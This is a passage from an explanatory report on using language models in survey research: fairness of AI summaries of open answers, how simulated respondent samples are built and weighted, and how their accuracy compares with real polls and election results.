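Summaries can also underrepresent people because of when they speak or in what language. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 debates in the European Parliament. Another model tried to reconstruct each speech from the summary alone, and the researchers compared the result with the original. Two Claude models represented early speakers best. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, favoured late speakers and left out many in the middle entirely. Speaking order had the least effect in GPT-5. Speakers of languages with less text online were generally represented less well than English speakers, even when the models worked from official translations.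 Order made no meaningful difference in the deliberation study, which used written comments instead of speeches.

### How summarising in batches can lose a view

When there are too many answers to process at once, researchers may split them into batches, summarise each batch and then combine the results. The following calculation is hypothetical.

Suppose 1,000 customers answer an open question and 8 percent of them raise a certain complaint. A model takes the answers in random batches of ten and keeps only themes that at least two people in the batch raise. The chance that a batch keeps the complaint is one minus the chance that nobody in it raises the complaint, minus the chance that exactly one person does:

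1 − 0.92¹⁰ − 10 × 0.08 × 0.92⁹ ≈ 0.19

For a view that half the customers raise, the same calculation gives 1 − 0.5¹⁰ − 10 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.99. Over 100 batches, the expected results are:

| | Raised by 8% | Raised by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who raise it | 80 | 500 |
| Batches that keep it | 19 | 99 |
| Customers counted in those batches | 42 | 499 |

If the final step keeps only themes found in at least half of the batches, it will almost certainly leave out the complaint. If it adds up the customer counts for each theme, the complaint appears in the report at about 4 percent, half its true share. Either method leaves the more common view almost unaffected.

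The loss comes from applying the threshold inside each batch. If the threshold applied to all 1,000 answers at once, the complaint would pass with its 80 supporters. In *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a survey of software developers, three models each read all the answers in a category. The researchers kept a theme that only one model had found if at least three respondents supported it. This rule protects most rare views in a large survey, though it drops one with only two supporters.

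Summarising in stages can even help. Cunningham and colleagues had the models summarise each speech separately, under headings such as "issue" and "position", before combining the summaries. When they added a step that grouped the material by heading, the method reduced the effect of speaking order in all five models, but it did not remove the differences between languages and parties.

### How much space should a rare view get?

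A summary must leave something out, and whether an omission is a fault depends on the standard. Researchers use two main kinds of standard.

Under a proportional standard, each group's share of the summary should match its share of the source. This works badly when one group repeats itself. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, give the example of a product with 67 percent positive reviews, mostly about two topics, and 33 percent negative reviews, spread evenly over four. If each reviewer raises one topic and the summary has six sentences, the standards lead to different summaries:

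| Standard | Positive sentences | Negative sentences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 4 | 2 | Repeats praise and omits two complaints |
| Coverage-based | 2 | 4 | Includes all six topics once |

Under a coverage-based standard, people in each group should have the same chance of finding their view in the summary. Li and colleagues measure this with a score called Equal Coverage, which is the average gap between each group's coverage and the coverage of all reviews, with zero meaning perfectly equal. If a typical summary sentence reflects 30 percent of positive reviews, 15 percent of negative ones and 25 percent of all reviews, the score is (0.05 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.075. On Amazon reviews, 13 models from 2024 or earlier scored between 0.068 and 0.088, which is slightly less equal than the 0.062 scored by sentences picked at random from the reviews.

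Coverage-based summaries can overrepresent minority views. In the example, four of the six sentences are negative, although two thirds of reviewers were happy. Such summaries therefore need to include how many people hold each view.

Research on elections has a rule, called justified representation, for which groups are entitled to a place. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) applies it. If a summary of n people's opinions has room for k points, then in any group of at least n/k people who share an opinion, at least one person must approve of a point in the summary. With 1,000 customers and ten points, the threshold is 100 people, so the rule doesn't cover the 80 customers with the complaint. It would cover them if the summary had 13 points, which lowers the threshold to 77.

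The guarantee is weak because it is met even if just one member approves of a point on a different subject. It also requires data on who approves of what. Some online platforms collect this by having participants vote on one another's statements, but ordinary interview studies do not. Hafid and colleagues compared several ways of selecting opinions and found that none was best on all three of representation, diversity and consensus.

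All these standards depend on how many respondents raise a point, but a point can be worth reporting for other reasons. A bank would want to know that its app locks out blind customers even if only one respondent in 1,000 had said so.

### Remedies and their costs

Cunningham and colleagues found that telling the model to give all speakers equal attention, the easiest remedy to try, did not reduce the effect of speaking order.

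A stronger remedy is to code every answer and count the people behind each view before the model writes anything. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this on film reviews. A model recorded each critic's opinion of seven aspects, such as plot and pacing, a formula combined the opinions, and a second model only put the result into words. Another model then scored the summaries. Compared with a method that left the combining to the model, Llama 3.2 3B's score for covering opinions rose from 1.45 to 6.89 out of 10. GPT-5's coverage score barely changed, and its score for showing where critics disagreed fell from 6.66 to 5.13. Counting first seems most useful with weak models. A drawback of the fixed list is that a critic who cared mainly about the music would have had no category.

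Choosing categories for people's views also involves judgement. *When Models Disagree* (2026), a paper on analysing public comments, treats differences between models and prompts as something to examine, because an accuracy score can hide disputed choices about those categories.

Asking the model to count opinions in the same prompt that requests the summary is less work but less reliable. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) told models to work out how many reviews were positive or negative before summarising them. This lowered GPT-4o mini's score on one measure of unfairness from about 31 to 27, but raised the smaller Llama 3.1 8B's score from 28 to 34.

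Researchers can also ask for a separate list of views that only a few people raised. The list preserves rare opinions without giving them the same prominence as common ones, but someone has to read it, and much of it may be noise. In the developer survey, about 11 percent of responses had problems such as an answer in the wrong field or a bare "N/A".

To represent demographic minorities better, a researcher can recruit more people from small groups or summarise each group's answers separately. Recruiting costs money, and the researcher must then weight the counts so that the extra people don't distort the totals. Separate summaries require personal data and can make a group look more united than it is. They also do little for someone with a rare opinion in a large group. Given what Subbiah and colleagues found, it is probably safer not to tell the model which group it is summarising.

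Finally, the summary can include quotes with respondent numbers for every point. These are usually used to check what the summary includes, but a researcher who links all the supporting answers to each point can also list the respondents linked to none and read what they said. This takes extra coding, and the quotes can reduce privacy. For example, a quote about screen readers may identify the only blind customer in the study.

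## How is a simulated survey sample made, and how much do the maker's choices change it?

A simulated survey starts with a list of the people it should contain. The researcher can copy the details of real respondents from an existing survey or draw them from population statistics. A researcher who uses population statistics needs to account for how often characteristics occur together. If 15 percent of a population is retired and 15 percent is under 25, drawing age and retirement status separately would make about 2 percent of the sample retired people under 25.

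The researcher then turns each entry into a persona and adds a question with its answer options. An invented prompt might read:

> You are a 45-year-old woman in a small town in Ohio. You finished high school, your household earns about $60,000 a year and you usually vote Republican. Answer as this person would.
>
> How worried are you about the cost of health care?
> Very worried / Somewhat worried / Not very worried / Not at all worried
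>
> Return only the wording of one option.

The model returns an answer, such as "Somewhat worried", and a program converts it into a number. The researcher opens a new session, so that the model has no record of the last answer, and sends the next question or the next persona. Some researchers repeat each interview. *Tastes without distinction* (2026), a study of cultural tastes, generated several simulated respondents for every real one. The researcher then weights all the answers to match the population and calculates the share for each option.

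### What goes into the persona

The simplest personas contain only demographics. Longer ones add a backstory, such as why a woman moved to Ohio. If a model writes the backstories, the simulated people may be more consistent than real ones, because their life stories and their answers come from the same source. If the researcher writes them, the sample contains only the variety the researcher thought of. *Your Next Respondent Might Be an LLM*, NIM's set of guidelines for market researchers, notes this second limitation.

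A persona can also include a real person's answers to earlier survey questions. The most detailed personas each use a long interview with one person, as in Gallup's project with Simile.

Another approach is to train the model further on the results of past surveys instead of changing the prompt. According to *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), earlier research found that this brings the spread of a model's answers closer to that of human groups. However, past surveys don't contain opinions about later events.

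Any model has the same difficulty with events after its training data ends. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026), GPT models gave cutoff dates between June 2024 and August 2025, and Claude models gave June 2026. To simulate opinion on a more recent scandal, a researcher would have to put news reports in the prompt or let the model search for them. Searching makes the simulation harder to test, because the model might find the published poll it is supposed to predict. The GPT and Claude models in that study ran with their tools switched off.

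More detail does not necessarily make a simulated person more lifelike. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents, each based on one participant in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 details: the person's country, nine facts about their life and their answers to 21 questions about values, such as how much they cared about nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered, as these personas, 15 questions that the real participants had also answered, on subjects including trust, politics and climate change.

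The 31 persona details predicted 19 percent of the variation in people's answers, but 70 percent of the variation in Gemini's and 73 percent in GPT-5-mini's. Some of this gap is because the models' answers varied less overall. Still, the variation that the details predicted in the models' answers equaled 62 percent of the total variation in people's answers for Gemini and 47 percent for GPT-5-mini. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. A model tends to give the answer it associates with a profile, even though real people with that profile often disagree.

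That answer was often wrong for the individual participant. The models' answers correlated with those of the matched participants at 0.28 and 0.26. A simple statistical model that used the same 31 details, but was trained on other participants' answers, reached 0.44.

The models also relied heavily on details about a person that resembled the question. When GPT-5-mini answered a question about personal responsibility for climate change, the person's concern for nature accounted for 62 percent of the predictable variation. Among real people it accounted for 25 percent, and their country mattered more. A researcher who adds a personal value closely related to the survey's subject may therefore largely determine the answers.

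Suchecki and Florès tested this dependence by removing the three most influential details for each question from 1,000 personas. About 53 percent of GPT-5-mini's answers changed, compared with 30 percent when they sent the same prompt again. Removing the details also made the answers more uniform, raising the most common option's average share from 45 to 55 percent.

The study used two models and English prompts. It always placed the values just before the question, which may have increased their influence. Florès founded a company that offers synthetic samples.

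### One answer or a figure for every option

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A researcher can read these probabilities instead of collecting one answer. Suppose a model gives "Very" a probability of 0.60, "Somewhat" 0.20 and words that begin none of the options 0.20. Dividing each of the first two by their sum, 0.80, gives 75 percent for "Very worried" and 25 percent for "Somewhat worried".

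*Survey Response Generation* (2025) describes two problems with this method. Many providers report probabilities for only the most likely tokens, so an unlikely option may have none. The model may also begin with "My answer is", so the first token contains no information about its choice. Researchers can deal with the second problem by supplying those opening words and reading the probabilities of what follows.

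*QSTN* (2025), which presents software for giving questionnaires to models, includes two further methods. The model can state a percentage for every option, or it can answer in its own words and have a later step sort the answer. Some consumer researchers use a version of the second method called semantic similarity rating.

The choice of method can greatly affect accuracy. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, had GPT-4o answer 100 Pew questions as 100 different personas. The error, measured as the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match Pew's results, was 46 percent. It was 22 percent when they asked the model once per question, without a persona, to estimate the percentages for the whole population.

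The personas did badly partly because the model kept giving the same answer. Jang and colleagues ran 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times each, and in 57 of them the answer never changed. In a simpler test, they told the model to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. It answered A in all 200 calls, although it could state the correct percentages when asked.

Reading the probabilities would not have solved this, because the model's most likely option was at least 40 times as likely as the next one across the tests of this kind. Raising the temperature, the setting for randomness, would not have solved it either, since some questions needed a temperature of about 17 and the maximum is 2. The training that teaches models to follow instructions seems to be part of the cause, because three smaller models came closer to the requested percentages before this training than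 after it.

Asking for percentages produces no individual respondents, so a researcher cannot see whether the people who worry about health care also want higher taxes. The model may also have recalled some of Pew's published results. For researchers who need individual answers, Jang and colleagues suggest changing the order of the options and the wording of the question from call to call, which reduced the error by 21 percent. The added variety comes from the prompts, though, not from new information about people.

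### Weighting the answers

A simulated sample may contain groups in the wrong proportions. Post-stratification corrects this by dividing the population into cells, such as people with and without a degree, and weighting each cell by its true size:

population estimate = Σ (cell's share of the population × predicted answer in the cell)

Suppose the question is whether people support a new tax:

| Cell | Share of population | Simulated support | Actual support |
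|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| No degree | 60% | 45% | 35% |

The weighted estimate is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 45 = 55 percent. If half of the simulated respondents had degrees, their unweighted average would have been 57.5 percent, so weighting removes 2.5 points of error. But actual support is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 35 = 49 percent. Weighting does not correct the simulation's ten-point overestimate among people without a degree, so the estimate is above half when actual support is below half.

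Post-stratification does less for a simulated sample than for a human one because the maker of a simulation, unlike a pollster who cannot control who agrees to take part, can include every group in the right proportion from the start. The remaining errors are in the answers that the simulated respondents give.

### One question at a time or the whole questionnaire

Most researchers give the model one question, or a small block of questions, per session. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, found 75 preprints that simulated respondents. Of these, 66 used this method and 17 requested many answers at once; eight used both. Separate sessions prevent earlier answers from influencing later ones, but they take longer and are unlike real surveys, which people answer in one sitting.

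To compare the two methods, Lam and colleagues simulated the 2,012 Singaporeans who took part in the World Values Survey. They gave GPT-5.4 a persona with 14 demographic details for each person. With each method, they generated 30 copies of every person, or 60,360 simulated respondents. They then compared the simulated answers with the real ones on eight questions about immigration and 19 about whether acts such as divorce or theft are justifiable.

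| | Separate sessions | Whole questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 335 hours | 50 hours |
| Cost | $604 | $302 |
| Average error of the mean, in human standard deviations | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Share of the human standard deviation retained | 24% | 23% |
| Match with relations between human answers, immigration | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Match with relations between human answers, ethics | 0.57 | 0.69 |

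The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The last two rows are correlations, where a score of 1 would mean that the pairs of questions most closely related among people were also the most closely related in the simulation.

The faster method was at least as good on most measures and cost half as much, but neither method came close to the human data. On a scale from 0 to 2, Singaporeans averaged 1.24 on whether immigrants fill important jobs, while the simulated average was 2.00 with both methods, so nearly every simulated respondent agreed. When asked about theft, every simulated respondent gave the lowest possible answer. Simulated respondents gave the same answer as the person they were matched with only about 40 percent of the time.

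The choice of method could still change the conclusion on individual questions. The human average was 1.04 on whether immigration reduces crime, compared with 1.08 from the whole-questionnaire method and 1.51 from separate sessions. A researcher who looked only at this question would think the first method accurate and the second poor.

However, both methods missed the human average in the same direction on 24 of the 27 questions, so agreement between two ways of running a simulation is weak evidence that either is right. The study covers one model and one country, and the faster method may not do as well with other models or in other countries.

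### When a repeated simulation gives the same result

*Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a research centre's blog, describes a study by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr that tested whether simulated market research gives the same results when repeated, and whether those results match people's. The researchers ran a survey about plant-based alternatives to meat in three weekly waves, each with a new human sample from Prolific, and generated 21 simulated datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The combined data had 11,648 observations and 123 variables.

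They also compared three ways of generating the respondents. The simplest generated a batch of respondents from a single prompt. The iterative method generated them one after another. The two-stage method first created a varied set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample.

| Source of answers | Consistency between waves |
|---|---|
| Single-prompt batch | 0.59 |
| Iterative | 0.75 |
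| Two-stage | 0.86 |
| Human samples | 0.87 |

By this measure, the two-stage simulation was almost as repeatable as a survey of people. But average agreement with people's answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all simulated conditions, and the more elaborate methods improved it much less than they improved consistency. Demographics and broad preferences were fairly stable from week to week, while perceptions of products and relations between variables were less stable.

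A model that always gives a persona the same answer will be consistent even if that answer is wrong, so a vendor who shows that a simulation gives the same result every week has not shown that the result is accurate. Rerunning a study is still useful for finding unstable results, but it is not always possible. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) could not test a later version of its prompt on four models because the provider had withdrawn them or kept limiting access.

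### Choosing among many versions

Whoever makes a simulated sample must choose a model, a temperature, a persona, a prompt format and a way of collecting answers. A few options for each produce hundreds of versions, many of them defensible. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tried 252 versions on data from 85 people who had completed two psychological scales. One measured belief that people get what they deserve, and the other compared feelings towards Black and white Americans.

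The two scales correlated at 0.26 among the real participants, but the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the usable simulations. The most accurate version used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave 0.24. The same set-up gave −0.18 at a temperature of 1.5 and zero at 0.5. An analyst could have defended settings that produced a positive correlation, a negative one or none.

The human correlation is itself uncertain because it comes from only 85 people. When Cummins split them into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, about the same as a typical simulation's error. This uncertainty does not explain why the simulations differed so much from one another, since they all imitated the same 85 people. Random variation in the output does not explain it either, because the range was just as wide among simulations with the temperature set to zero.

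Cummins then reran part of a 2023 study that had helped to popularise simulated samples. In that study, Argyle and colleagues had found that the relations between 11 survey items in simulated data closely matched those in a US election survey, with a correlation of 0.72. Cummins used 500 of the survey's respondents and 66 versions of the method. The 53 versions with enough usable answers gave correlations from 0.23 to 0.84. The version with the highest correlation used GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1.5, a combination that had done relatively poorly in the test with the two scales, so settings that work for one survey may not work for another.

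A model's reasoning effort setting may matter less. Suchecki and Florès note that when Pew compared models, it found similar match rates at low, medium and high effort.

Cummins recommends that researchers decide in advance what the simulation is for, which human data they will compare it with and how they will measure success. They should then report results for all plausible versions of the simulation, so readers can see whether the conclusion depends on one of them. If they want the best version, they should choose it using one part of the human data and test it on another.

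With the 85 participants, this test showed that the best version on one half had matched the human data by luck. It missed the human correlation by only 0.003 on that half, but on the other half it gave −0.02 when the human figure was 0.36. With the 500 election survey respondents, the chosen version was much more consistent, scoring 0.88 on the first half and 0.80 on the second. Cummins attributes the difference mainly to sample size, so picking a reliable version can take several hundred real interviews.

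## Do simulated samples match the results of real polls?

Much of the interest in simulated samples goes back to *Out of One, Many*, a 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues that used GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. The researchers took real participants from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters, and turned each person's answers into a short first-person description. The details included race, gender, age, state, party, ideology, churchgoing and interest in politics. Each description ended with an unfinished sentence about the person's vote, and the researchers recorded the probability GPT-3 gave to each candidate's name as the next words.

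They averaged these probabilities and compared them with how the participants said they had voted:

| Election | Republican share, survey | Republican share, GPT-3 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 1.3 |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 4.5 |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 6.0 |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have included the result of the 2020 election. The error was largest that year, at six points, but that is still fairly small for a model trained on no text about the campaign.

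According to *AI-generated survey data*, an online summary of the research, individuals' predicted votes also matched their reported votes well, with a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94, although the method failed for independents. In another experiment, Argyle and colleagues asked GPT-3 to list words that a person with a given background would use to describe Democrats and Republicans. Human judges thought people had written about 61 percent of GPT-3's lists, the same share as for lists that people had written.

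Argyle and colleagues argued that a language model contains many political slants, one for each kind of person whose writing it learned from, and that describing a person to the model brings out the matching slant. They called this property "algorithmic fidelity". Earlier researchers had mostly treated a model's political bias as a single slant in all its output. If algorithmic fidelity held generally, a researcher could survey any group by describing its members to the model.

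The vote test is easy, however, because the descriptions included party. About nine in ten Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidate, so a program that used only party would also predict most votes correctly. It would fail for independents, as GPT-3 did. No single trait predicts people's answers this well on questions about tipping or water bills.

Other early results were less encouraging. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared several models with Pew surveys and found that every human subgroup they examined was more representative of the public than any of the models. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, which developers do to make chatbots helpful, made the match worse. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) repeated the persona approach with ChatGPT and found problems with how its answers varied and how they related to each other.

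### The Pew experiment

Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, September 2026) compared high-quality polls of real people with answers from models given profiles of survey-takers. Chapekis and colleagues concluded that the simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly. Errors were especially common for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults, and results varied by model.

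In the chapter on how well the samples replicate public opinion, Chapekis and colleagues report that the simulated respondents made some answers look nearly universal, which distorts the topline percentages. If 70 percent of people favour a policy and almost every simulated respondent does, the simulation correctly shows majority support but hides most of the opposition. A campaign that wanted to know only which side was ahead might not notice the error.

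The simulated respondents were also overconfident on factual questions. Pollsters often ask such questions to find out how many people don't know the answer. A model can usually give the correct answer, but it has to predict which simulated respondents would get it wrong and which would admit to being unsure. A persona that lists age, education and party provides little basis for that prediction.

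### Verasight's tests

Verasight has run a series of tests with different human samples. In the first, Morris compared simulated answers with a poll of 1,500 US adults in June 2025. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* later concluded from this test that a simulation can come close to real poll results on questions that are asked often and divide the parties sharply. The error on Donald Trump's approval rating was about four points, but the model did badly on less familiar questions.

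Verasight sells human surveys, so it could pick questions it expects a model to get wrong. For a later test, reported in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions in December 2025, and put these to 2,000 US adults. A model then predicted each participant's answers from the person's demographic traits. Its predictions did not reproduce the human pattern of answers on either political or non-political questions. Using outside questions only partly addresses the concern, because Verasight still ran the simulation itself.

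Morris and colleagues then tried to give the approach its best chance by building the strongest simulation they could. They compared it with data from Verasight's own panel:

| Question | Error in points |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate people would vote for in a House election | 1.8 |
| Trump approval | 2.1 |
| Average of 16 political questions | 6.6 |
| Largest error | 12.8 |

The first two results are good, with errors about twice the roughly one point expected from sampling alone. The error on Trump approval was half that of the first test. The two tests used different polls and methods, however, so the improvement is not necessarily due to better models.

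An error of 12.8 points is too large for most purposes. It could turn 56 percent support for a proposal into 43 percent, reversing the finding about what the majority wants. Someone who commissions a simulation also cannot tell from the output whether a question was easy or hard to simulate. Morris and colleagues conclude that simulated samples can reproduce topline results for partisan opinion on a narrow set of prominent political questions.

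The simulation did well on the questions where people need it least. Pollsters ask about presidential approval every week, and approval usually changes slowly. A client could copy last week's polling average for free and would often be within two points. To be useful, a simulation has to beat that average or do well where no recent poll exists.

### Why partisan questions are easier

The pattern arises partly because errors within the parties can cancel on a partisan question but add up on other questions. Suppose half the population is Republican and half is Democratic, and two simulations get their opinions wrong. The first exaggerates each party's majority by giving every member the party's most common answer. The second shrinks the majority by moving each party's result halfway towards 50 percent.

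| | Approve of the president | Want a bridge repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans, actual | 90% | 65% |
| Democrats, actual | 10% | 65% |
| Topline, actual | 50% | 65% |
| Topline, exaggerating simulation | 50% | 100% |
| Topline, flattening simulation | 50% | 57.5% |

Both simulations get overall presidential approval exactly right because their errors for the two parties cancel. The exaggerating simulation puts approval ten points too high among Republicans and ten points too low among Democrats, while the flattening one puts it 20 points too low among Republicans and 20 points too high among Democrats. On the bridge question, the errors for the two parties are in the same direction and don't cancel, so the exaggerating simulation is off by 35 points overall and the flattening one by 7.5.

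The numbers are invented, but both faults occur in real tests. Chapekis and colleagues found exaggerated differences between groups, while Morris and colleagues' simulation pulled both parties towards an even split. So an accurate approval rating is little reason to trust the same simulation on a question about bridges.

### How accurate are the human polls?

These errors look smaller beside the differences between some human samples. Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* describes research led by Michael Muthukrishna and Ben Warner, both of the London School of Economics. Warner also works at Electric Twin, a company that sells simulated respondents. The researchers gave the same questionnaire to people on several survey platforms, using identical quotas for the kinds of people included. Estimates of how people would vote differed by 10 to 20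 points between platforms. The researchers also found that simulated answers could capture "central tendencies similar to real respondents".

Warner's employer benefits from this conclusion, but the differences between platforms do make simulations hard to test. If a party gets 30 percent on one platform and 45 percent on another, a simulation that gives 38 percent is seven or eight points off either result, yet might be closer to the truth than both. A vendor could also choose the platform whose results best match its product's.

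Differences between survey platforms do not make a simulation accurate. Muthukrishna and Warner's team attributed the differences largely to who was on each platform, and researchers can reduce them by recruiting and weighting better. Researchers can also compare a simulation with a probability sample, an official statistic or an election result instead of an opt-in panel. The claim that a simulation is "as good as a survey" means little unless the person making it says which survey.

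### Is the model remembering published polls?

Training text includes many published polls, so a model asked to simulate opinion on abortion or gun control may partly repeat their results, which researchers call memorisation. The simulation then looks accurate in a test but provides no new information, and it can become inaccurate as soon as opinion changes.

Memorisation can affect a simulation even when each simulated respondent answers separately. The model's training data may show that nearly all Republicans approve of a president and hardly any Democrats do, and the model may answer as each persona accordingly. If the personas include the right mix of parties, their answers will add up to roughly the published figure, say 43 percent approval, even if the model doesn't recall that figure.

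Knowledge of past polls may help a model predict new results, just as people who know from past polls how the parties differ can often make a sensible guess about opinion on a new bill. But a test on old questions cannot distinguish a model that applies this knowledge to new cases from one that only repeats it. Verasight's good results on approval and House voting fit either explanation, because these are among the most frequently published poll questions in the United States.

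The clearest check is an out-of-sample test. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) compares GPT-3.5 with households in the Bank of England's inflation attitudes survey. The model's training text ended in September 2021, before the surge in British prices, so it could not have memorised how people reacted. The researchers gave it personas and information about recent prices. Its answers followed the survey's overall results and the official statistics over short horizons. Its answers, like people's, were also highly sensitive to food prices.

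This is some of the better evidence that a model can do more than repeat old polls. But the prompts supplied the price data, which are closely related to people's inflation expectations. The test shows that the model could turn news about prices into plausible expectations. It is less informative about questions where a researcher has no such data to supply. The researchers also found that the model had no consistent understanding of how consumer price inflation works.

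Another test is to change the wording of a known question. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and had both people and models rate them. The models' ratings resembled people's significantly less on the new versions, though the size of the drop varied between models. Changing one word can completely change a scenario's meaning, as when someone breaks a window to get into an empty house rather than a burning one. A model that has learned the usual judgement of the original scenario may repeat it after the edit.

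The scenarios are not opinion polls, and a model could fail on them because it overlooks details in the text rather than because it has memorized the originals. Schröder and colleagues advise researchers to check how well models match people in their own experiment instead of relying on earlier results. The same advice applies to a pollster who changes the wording of a standard question.

A third approach is unlearning, further training that aims to remove particular information from a model. Researchers could make a copy of a model forget the published results of an inflation survey, then run the same simulation on the original and the copy. If the copy did much worse, the original was probably relying on the published figures. If the copy did just as well, either the figures did not matter or it had not forgotten them, so the researchers would also have to check that it could no longer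 state them. Unlearning can also damage related knowledge, such as how prices affect household budgets, which could make the copy do worse even if the original had not relied on the published figures.

### The 2026 Senate elections

An election gives simulations a test that does not depend on another survey. For the 14 Senate races of its out-of-sample test, Verasight compared the simulated forecasts, fixed five weeks before the vote, with polling averages from the same day:

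| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error of the margin, in points | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The margin is the difference between the Democratic and Republican shares, leaving out other candidates. Each point that moves from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two points, so an error of 8.3 points in the margin is an error of about 4.2 points in each candidate's share. The polls' error in each candidate's share is about 3.2 points.

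The simulation was less accurate on both measures, but 14 races are too few to show how much worse it is. If the errors were independent and roughly normally distributed, two equally accurate methods would show a gap this large by chance about a third of the time. Comparing the methods race by race could be more conclusive, since both forecast the same contests. But forecasts often miss in the same direction across many states in one year, so 14 races provide less information than 14 independent tests would.

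The number of winners predicted correctly is even weaker evidence, because the two methods differ by only one race. It is also a crude measure, because a forecast of 49 percent for a candidate who wins with 51 counts as wrong, while a forecast of 70 percent for one who wins with 55 counts as right.

Verasight used preliminary returns. Ballots counted later could change the margins, and therefore both error figures, and could change the winner of a very close race. They are unlikely to erase a large gap between the two error figures, but the gap here is less than two points.

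The test also covers only one combination of model, personas, prompts and weighting. Cummins's experiments showed how much such choices can change a result, so another company's simulation might have done considerably better or worse. The comparison was also demanding, because a polling average combines many surveys whose errors partly cancel out. It is still the right comparison for a campaign or a newspaper, which can look up the average for free.

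The simulation did worse than human polling even in a year that Michael Dimock of Pew Research Center expected to be unusually hard for polls. A few days before the vote, he warned about fake respondents, simulated surveys and unknowns in the election itself, although he did not think polls had become worse (Dimock, 2026, *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*).

Fixing the forecasts early ruled out one form of memorisation, but a model could still use what it had learned about the candidates or a state's earlier elections. Although this is legitimate in a forecast, it means that an accurate result would not show that the simulated voters added anything. A tester could check by comparing the simulation with a simple formula based on each state's last presidential vote and the national mood. If the formula did as well, there would be little reason to simulate individual voters.

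### Why more simulated respondents do not help

A vendor can produce 5,000 simulated respondents almost as easily as 500, and a larger sample sounds more reliable. To see why it hardly helps, split the error into bias, which is the amount by which the method would be off even with an unlimited sample, and random variation, which depends on how many respondents it uses. For a yes-or-no question, the typical total error is:

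error = √(bias² + p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share who say yes and n is the number of respondents. Suppose p is 0.5 and the bias is six points, or 0.06. With 500 respondents, the error is √(0.0036 + 0.0005) = 0.064, or 6.4 points. With 5,000, it is √(0.0036 + 0.00005) = 0.060, or 6.0 points.

| Respondents | Error with no bias, in points | Error with a six-point bias, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
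| 500 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 6.0 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 6.0 |

The middle column describes an ideal random sample of people. A sample of about 70 would have an error of six points, the same as an unlimited number of simulated answers with this bias. Real polls have some bias too. A human poll of 1,000 with a bias of three points would have an error of about 3.4 points. That is well below six, but interviewing more people in the same way would not reduce it much.

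Morris and colleagues measured an even smaller fall for the same increase, from 6.8 to 6.7 points. The formula predicts a fall from 6.8 to about 6.5 if every question splits people evenly. The predicted and measured figures may not match exactly, because random variation is smaller when an answer is rare or very common, and the measured figure is an average over several questions. Almost all of the error that Morris and colleagues measured was bias.

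A larger simulated sample also makes the usual margin of error more misleading. For 5,000 respondents, the margin is plus or minus 1.4 points, a range that would exclude the true figure if the bias were six points. Averaging results from several models would help only if their biases were in different directions.

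## Which groups do simulated samples misrepresent?

A simulation can match the topline and still be wrong about every group, because errors in opposite directions cancel:

topline error = Σ (group's share of the population × error in the group)

In this sum, an estimate that is too high counts as a positive error and one that is too low as a negative error.

In their test on 16 political questions, Morris and colleagues measured the average error for each party as well as for the whole population:

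| Group | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Whole population | 6.6 |
| Independents | 10.4 |
| Republicans | 11.7 |
| Democrats | 13.8 |

If no errors had cancelled, the topline error would have been the weighted average of the three party figures, which is at least 10.4 points regardless of the parties' sizes. Cancellation therefore reduced the topline error by at least 3.8 points.

Polls of people are also less accurate for groups than for the total, because each group contains fewer people. In a random sample of 1,000 that includes 330 Republicans, the typical random error on an evenly split question is about 1.6 points for the full sample and 2.8 for the Republicans, both far below 11.7. When Morris and colleagues raised the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000, the party errors stayed at around 11 points, so small group sizes did not cause them.

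### The groups with the largest errors

In Pew's experiment, Chapekis and colleagues found that the simulations were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. According to Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling, the wider research similarly finds that simulations tend to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate disagreement.

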